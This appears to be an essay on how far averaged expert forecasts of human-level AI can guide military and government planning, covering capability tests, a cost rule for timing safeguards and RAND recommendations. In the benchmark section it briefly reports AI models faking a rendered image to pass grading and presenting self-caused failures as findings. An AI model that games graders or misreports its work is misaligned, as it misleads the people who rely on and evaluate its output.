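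People usually defend the average much as Grace defends the surveys, by arguing that an outsider's own guess is just as untested. The average is therefore a reasonable default, though it should take less evidence to overturn than a judgment based on real expertise. 80,000 Hours similarly concludes that there are no experts who can say when AGI will arrive, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Its writer prefers to work directly from the evidence about AI progress and uses expert opinion mainly as a check.

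The last objection is that experts disagree too widely to justify any single probability. In Adamczewski's merged data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. An outsider might say only that the chance is somewhere in that range. They then couldn't call full automation by 2048 likely or unlikely, since the range includes 50%.

A range of probabilities describes an outsider's ignorance better than one number does, but it is awkward to act on. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 20%, somebody whose range is 1% to 60% can't tell whether to take it. They need a further rule, such as acting on the highest figure, but then whoever gave that figure effectively makes the decision. A pooled probability avoids this. It is sensible to use the pooled number when a decision requires one, and to publish the range beside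 it so that nobody mistakes the number for knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, which they can't learn from a range or an average.

80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts isn't a reason to do nothing. If 30% of experts say an airplane is going to explode and 70% say it won't, a passenger should act as though there were a significant risk of an explosion.

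To accept this argument, the passenger only has to admit that they can't confidently dismiss everyone who is worried. That is a much smaller concession than adopting the average, and it doesn't imply that early dates are probable. The comparison is also somewhat generous to AI forecasters, because aviation engineers have studied many failed aircraft and nobody has studied an arrival of AGI. The same reasoning applies to late forecasts. If many experts expect AGI after 2060, that is a reason not to count on having it by 2040. Still, the argument succeeds against people who treat disagreement among experts as an excuse to ignore the subject, and it doesn't depend on a central year.

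### Whether "many cognitive tasks" still needs a forecast

Most of the forecasts in the first table concern machines that can do everything, or nearly everything, people do. A more modest claim is that AI can match people across many cognitive tasks. By late 2026, researchers can check that claim by giving AI those tasks.

The widest such test of paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 240 freelance projects, including product design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with that of a professional who has already done it for pay. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

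When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. Less than eight months after the launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

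In the Center's own tests, which produced the 15.8%, each model had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The results therefore show what AI can do with good equipment and plenty of time, which is the right thing to measure for a question about capability.

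Human grading was essential. The Center built an AI judge that matched the human evaluators on older models, but it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Anyone who judges AI's abilities by tests that other AI systems grade should allow for this kind of error.

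Epoch AI got a more sobering result when it tested AI on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models got about as much background as a new employee and no human help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

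That doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made that mistake would waste time and mislead colleagues, and catching it would take someone who knew enough about the subject.

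A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models again in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. The averages had diverged, with 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try and the staff now partly automate it.

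The two sets of results are compatible. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with one freelancer's finished work in many fields, while Epoch AI applies its own standards to a handful of research tasks that call for judgment. Epoch AI's sample is small and comes from a single organization, so it is better evidence of how AI fails than of how often it fails.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of the economy, with more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 job tasks. The evaluations show broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so its results can't show what share of all work AI can do. But they make it hard to argue that AI's progress is confined to a few specialties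 such as programming.

In mathematics and software, AI now does things that few people, if any, could do. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system from an empty folder. After eight days, more than 1,000 agents had produced a prototype that starts up on a laptop and has file storage, windows and a login screen.

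Ordinary workers have also started to hand work over to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor, though one task is a small part of a job.

Together, these results settle the modest claim that AI already performs at a professional level on many cognitive tasks in many fields, without any need to average forecasts. The claim that it does so on most tasks is harder to support. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model still loses to the freelancer on nearly three projects in five. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Even that definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a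 computer is only one task among many.

### What the tests leave open

A model that can do a task once may not do it every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so its accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and 91%. It is 62.5% if the model always gets the same questions right and always gets the others wrong, and 91% if every question is equally hard, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625.

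The difference matters to an employer. A worker who always fails at the same known tasks is easy to manage, because somebody else can do those tasks, but if the errors fall at random, someone has to check all the work.

Robots have also improved quickly at physical work, from a lower starting point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive in a real factory, but it means one failure in every 25 attempts at a single repetitive job in a place built for machines. Wiring an old house is much less predictable, and neither result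 shows how soon a robot could do it.

No test of this kind can establish that AI meets HLMI's requirement of doing every task. If a model matched the professionals on all 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, it could still fail at up to about one in 80 similar projects, at 95% confidence. The index also contains no physical work. LEAP's standard is higher too, a 90th-percentile professional rather than one freelancer.

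Forecasts are still needed for the tasks that AI will take longest to master, and the tests give little help in dating those. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can finish, assuming that work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. However, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly.

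## What weight the average can bear in military and policy planning

Someone who adopts the average forecast still has to choose a date to act. A government may build a safeguard too early and pay for years of unneeded upkeep, or build it too late and be unprotected when human-level AI arrives. The forecast's central year is the best target only if these two mistakes are equally bad.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

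Suppose a government wants a safeguard against HLMI ready by year r. Each year the safeguard is ready before HLMI arrives causes a loss of E, and each year HLMI exists without the safeguard causes a loss of L. F(r) is the probability that HLMI has arrived by year r.

Putting the safeguard off for another year saves E if HLMI still hasn't arrived, which has a probability of 1 − F(r). It costs an extra L if HLMI has arrived, which has a probability of F(r). Waiting makes sense while the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

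E × (1 − F(r)) = L × F(r), which gives F(r) = E / (E + L)

The government should therefore be ready in the quantile year for the probability E/(E + L). Business schools teach the same rule for deciding how many newspapers a vendor should stock. Applied to the 2023 ESPAI forecasts, it gives these dates:

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Probability | Be ready for HLMI by | Be ready for FAOL by |
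|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% | 2110 | 2843 |
| The same | 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Four times as much | 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| Nine times as much | 10% | 2027 | 2037 |

Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million a year to keep ready, and each year without it after HLMI arrives costs $900 million. The best date to have it ready is then 2027. If we draw straight lines between the forecast's known points, aiming for 2047 instead would save an expected 13.8 years of upkeep, worth about $1.4 billion, but add an expected 6.2 years without protection, costing about $5.6 billion.

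The unexplained gap between HLMI and FAOL matters less to a planner who mainly fears being late, because the two forecasts reach a 10% probability only ten years apart. Based on the median answers of LEAP's experts, the best date for a safeguard against AGI is about 2057 if being early and being late are equally bad, and 2039 if being late is four times as bad. If being early is more than four times as bad as being late, there is no good date this century, because the probability of AGI never gets above 80%.

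### When to start

The date to start a project is the date it must be ready minus the lead time, which can be very long for military equipment. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a study of prediction in the US Department of Defense, reports that new equipment takes decades to get from conception to mass production. The department then typically expects to use it for at least 20 years.

Urgent purchases can be slow too. By 2005, insurgents in Iraq were using all the major kinds of roadside bomb, which caused 50% to 80% of American deaths there between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008. The Pentagon still took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles designed to withstand the bombs.

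A two-year program that starts at the beginning of 2027 is ready in 2029, when the ESPAI forecast gives HLMI about a 15% chance of having arrived. That is the best date if being a year late is a little under six times as bad as being a year early. A twenty-year program with the same start is ready in 2047, which is the best date only if the two are equally bad. If a planner thinks being late is worse, the twenty-year program should have started earlier.

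A central estimate of 2047 leaves about twenty years, so planners have reason to begin now on a program that will take that long.

Setting up an office can take as long as building equipment. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. At that pace, it would fill the tenth in about 2034. The department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

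The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI models means little militarily, because armed forces take years to turn the technology into a battlefield advantage. ESPAI's date for HLMI is a forecast of when it will be feasible, so a defence ministry has to add this delay to estimate when a rival's forces will change.

### Limits of the rule

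The rule assumes each late year causes the same loss, but some losses happen only once. Suppose HLMI arriving without a safeguard immediately causes a disaster with a loss of K. Waiting another year saves E but risks losing K, so the safeguard is worth having once the chance of HLMI arriving in the next year exceeds E/K.

If the safeguard costs $100 million a year and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the safeguard is worth having in any year when the chance of HLMI arriving, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is above 1%. This test uses the yearly chance, not the forecast's central year. In the ESPAI forecast, that chance is between 2% and 4% from 2027 to 2047, so the safeguard is worth having immediately. If the disaster would cost only $2 billion, the threshold is 5%, and the safeguard isn't worth having in any of those years.

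The 10% year also moves later as time passes without HLMI. If 2027 ends without it, someone who still trusts the 2023 forecast should rescale the remaining 90% of probability to 100%, which moves the 10% year to about 2031. A planner whose 10% year is always a few years away hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

A larger practical problem is the great uncertainty about how much worse it is to prepare too late than too early. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, rather than equally bad, the planning date moves twenty years earlier, from 2047 to 2027. ESPAI's newest survey moved the central estimate by only five years. A ministry may therefore learn more from studying how much harm a delay would do than from commissioning another survey. The early quantile years are also sensitive to the pooling method, so 2027 is too unreliable to use as a deadline, though it is a good reason not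 to treat 2047 as one.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The rule also assumes that preparing for HLMI doesn't change when it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review from April 2026, points out that forecasts of an early arrival attract money and talent to AI, which can bring HLMI sooner, while forecasts of a late one can reduce investment or encourage complacency.

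The best example of a forecast that helps bring about its own outcome is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chipmakers adopted the trend as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called the result more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Such a forecast can be useful to everyone, but its accuracy is no longer evidence that the forecasters understood the technology.

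The effect is more dangerous between rivals. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, discusses proposals for an American crash program to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a program would make sense for a country that cared only about being first, but it might spur China to race as well. If the program made the United States ready four years sooner but the race brought AGI forward by three, the country would gain only one year of preparation.

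Forecasts can also delay AI. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in September 2026, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. When asked about the risk of extinction, President Trump said the real concern was failing to win the AI race. If the companies slow down because they expect dangerous AI soon, the early forecasts will be wrong partly because people believed them. Late forecasts may similarly be wrong if fear of China leads Washington to speed up development.

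In *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040*, a briefing for defence planners, Cancian (2022) observes that countries end up fighting the conflicts they haven't prepared for, because preparing for a conflict deters it. An enemy who knows which war a country expects has a reason to start a different one.

Governments can limit these effects by preparing in ways that rivals have little reason to match. An office that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities is much less likely to start a race than a publicly announced program to build AGI before rivals do.

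### How official bodies use the forecasts

Defence planners have strong reasons to want a single forecast year. Cancian lists budgets, long-term purchases and the need to justify plans to Congress and the public. Danzig adds that an official who admits uncertainty weakens their department's claim to money and influence.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI but names no year for its arrival. It creates a steering committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyze the expected path of AI "across multiple time horizons", including technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and its authority ends in December 2027. That is enough time to write a strategy,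 but the committee will need a successor to follow AI over several time horizons.

Some forecasts cover a window instead of a single year. In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), five officers at the US Army War College answer a question from the general in charge of Army Futures Command about how soldiers and machines will work together between 2030 and 2040. They put the chance that this teamwork will fundamentally reshape warfare at 71% to 85%, with moderate confidence in their analysis. A probability for a whole decade represents the uncertainty better than an average year does, although "fundamentally reshape" is so vague that the forecast will be hard to score.

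The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment concludes that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. That date is a rival's goal, so a planner shouldn't count it as another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Some groups rely on the direction in which forecasts are moving. According to a January summary from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a discussion of AGI gave widely varying timelines, but several thought the shift toward earlier dates strengthened the case for planning early. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* similarly found that foreign policy experts disagreed about most aspects of AI in 2035, but almost all agreed that governments were falling behind.

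Defence readers also see much earlier dates. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in November on the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Comparing that date with ESPAI's 2047 means comparing the early end of a forecast with a median.

In RAND's exercises, officials and experts have to act on these dates. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

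The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who accepts the company's threshold has to conclude that AGI has already arrived, while someone who means a system that can run a whole war effort may think there are years left to act. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Averaging their forecasts would not have resolved these disagreements, which were about what had arrived and what it would do.

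### What RAND recommends

RAND's April 2026 review is the most detailed official-style guide to using these forecasts. It rates several signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent they are, not how accurately they predict a date.

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| The shift toward earlier timelines | High |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium |
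| Specific timeline predictions | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

Specific dates get a low rating because they have no track record and depend heavily on their assumptions. A planner can therefore trust that forecasters have become more concerned about the near future without trusting any specific year they predict.

RAND's review recommends using forecasts to build scenarios. Military staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11 without first agreeing on the odds, because both are serious and plausible enough to plan for. Agencies should plan for an early arrival of AGI in the same way. Forecasters could help by answering conditional questions, such as how a particular investment or diplomatic agreement would change a timeline. A 20% chance of an event is hard to use if nobody knows whether the government's choices would make it 10% or 30%.

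The review also proposes that planners who expect a long timeline revise their assumptions when AI can finish "multiweek" software projects on its own, or when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger has arguably been met already, since the prototype operating system that Fable 5.2 agents built in eight days would take a human programmer far longer than a few weeks. But an official who wanted to avoid reconsidering a plan could reply that eight days isn't "multiweek" or that the result was only a prototype. A useful trigger has to specify in advance whose working time counts, what standard the work must meet and who decides.

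A later chapter warns against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if officials must reconsider a plan when an indicator is met but remain free to decide what to do. Without that requirement, they could easily ignore the indicators.

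The review is less convincing when it says the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 is of "limited operational consequence". This is true for a new warship, which would not be ready by either date. But an evaluation team that takes two years to assemble could be ready by 2030 and not by 2027.

### Planning for a failed forecast

Danzig goes further than RAND and argues that the Pentagon should assume its long-term predictions will fail. In 1990, American defence planners didn't foresee the breakup of the Soviet Union, China's rapid rise or the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Predicting when something will happen is also harder than predicting what will happen. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices barely fell in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which suggests that the war's timing surprised even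 investors.

A group of experts could correctly predict that human-level AI is coming and what it will do, yet the average of their predicted dates could still be useless.

Danzig thinks scenarios help but don't solve the problem, because planners can't list every possible future. He also describes a case that counts against RAND's claim that plans for difficult scenarios usually work well in easier ones. During the Cold War, the Pentagon measured most of its investments against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, assuming that forces able to handle that could handle anything less. But in Iraq, its tanks needed more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily deliver, and its armored personnel carriers were especially vulnerable to roadside bombs. A plan for a sudden leap to superintelligence could also be of little help if AI instead spreads gradually through thousands of ordinary weapons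 and offices.

Danzig's remedies mostly reduce the need to predict. He recommends faster decisions, factories that can switch products, adaptable equipment that doesn't have to last for decades, and more competition between different designs. He also wants to postpone some choices, such as which software a vehicle will use, until late in its development.

The cost rule shows why preparing quickly is valuable. A planner who wants to be ready in 2031 can begin a two-year program in 2029, after seeing three more years of AI progress, but would have had to begin a twenty-year program in 2011. In one of Danzig's examples, a Pentagon research program showed that it could produce a million doses of a vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. A country with that ability needs hardly any forecast of which virus will come or when.

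### Whether high stakes justify planning for an early date

Many people want governments to prepare for early arrival because they think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. According to RAND's review, if AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't happen until 2050, governments that prepared will have acquired testing facilities and technical experts somewhat early, and both are useful anyway. DiMolfetta (2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI.

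Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that policymakers saw many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but didn't plan for the hardest forms those trends could take. Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to be ready to change their plans this decade, whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly.

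The objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any expense. As L grows, E/(E + L) approaches zero, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can conclude that every safeguard is overdue. RAND's review gives this objection equal space. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present needs, and badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones, hinder open-source developers and weaken defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented.

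The cost rule can account for the objection if planners calculate both costs properly. E, the cost of being early, should include the value of other uses of the money and staff. If including it triples E in the nine-to-one example, the probability rises from 10% to 25% and the best planning date for HLMI moves from 2027 to about 2034.

L should include only the damage that the measure would prevent. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion a year, and a program costing $1 billion a year would reduce that damage by 0.01%. The program would prevent $1 billion of damage a year, so E and L are equal and the median year is the right target, even though the disaster would cost ten thousand times as much as the program. The size of a disaster justifies acting before the median year only if the measure would prevent more damage each year than it costs.

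A third group thinks most sensible measures hardly depend on when AGI arrives. Mitre doesn't predict a date, and thinks preparing is prudent because AGI is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, add that people may never be able to tell exactly when AI crosses the threshold, and that increasingly advanced AI will transform armies and economies either way. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose measures such as a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, meant to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course AI takes.

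RAND's review calls such measures robust across scenarios, and contrasts them with those that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as imposing strict safety rules at once or waiting before helping workers adjust. This argument is most persuasive for testing facilities, technical expertise and international forums, all of which governments could already use. The date still matters, because a government has to decide how much to spend this year and which measures come first. The review acknowledges that many of its own recommendations would come too late on the shortest timelines.

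Planners can also misuse an early central year by abandoning projects that would finish after it. A 50% chance of AGI by 2030 leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later, in which case a project that finishes in 2032 would be ready in time or about two years late at most. That project may still be better than a weaker one that finishes in 2029.

### How much a central year should matter to each decision

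| Decision | What the planner needs to know | Weight of a central year |
|---|---|---|
| Long procurement | The chance of human-level AI throughout the equipment's life | Some |
| Force structure | When AI can reliably do particular military jobs | Some, if early and late changes cost about the same |
| Research budgets | Which research will stay useful on different timelines | Little |
| Evaluation capacity | How soon dangerous abilities could appear | Very little |
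| Arms control | What rivals believe and what inspectors can check | Very little |
| Emergency plans | Which crises are plausible | None |

A warship ordered in 2027 might enter service in 2047 and retire in 2067. The 2023 ESPAI forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and about 60% by 2067, so the ship has to be useful with or without it. The central year shows that neither possibility is remote, but it can't justify designing the ship for only one of them. The navy would do better to leave the choice of computers and crew size until late in construction.

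Force structure, meaning how many people an army has and in what roles, is the planning decision best suited to using a central year. An army that cuts its intelligence analysts too early will miss things, and one that cuts them too late will waste money and people it needs elsewhere. If these errors are about equally harmful, the median is the right target. But it should be the median date for when AI can do that job reliably inside an army, and the HLMI date is a poor substitute. AI could analyze satellite images decades before it can do every task, while the army might need years more to trust it with that work.

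RAND's review advises governments to fund research steadily, because programs and specialists take years to develop and are expensive to rebuild after a cut. A change in the central year from 2047 to 2042 is therefore no reason to double or halve a research budget, though it might justify moving some money toward projects that produce results sooner.

Work on evaluation capacity needs to start early. RAND points out that an AI system able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, and such a system could appear long before HLMI. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI becomes advanced, though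 they had little confidence that institutions could provide it. They mentioned underfunded testing and a lack of reliable benchmarks, problems that would remain even if forecasts put HLMI later.

In arms control, each government acts on its own estimate of when AGI will arrive and its guess at the other government's estimate. If both think AGI is decades away, they may see no need to negotiate. A government that thinks it will win within a year may refuse to stop. Mitre notes that a moratorium could reduce the risk of an uncontrollable AI but also let China or another country move ahead. An agreement therefore depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating, and limits based on what AI systems can do would be safer than limits based on a calendar year.

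Emergency plans don't need a forecast of human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in RAND's series, describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released a virus designed by AI. Rich Girven, a co-author, describes the purpose of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Officials in charge of such a response need to know who can close a laboratory and how quickly factories can produce a vaccine, whether HLMI is one year away or fifty.
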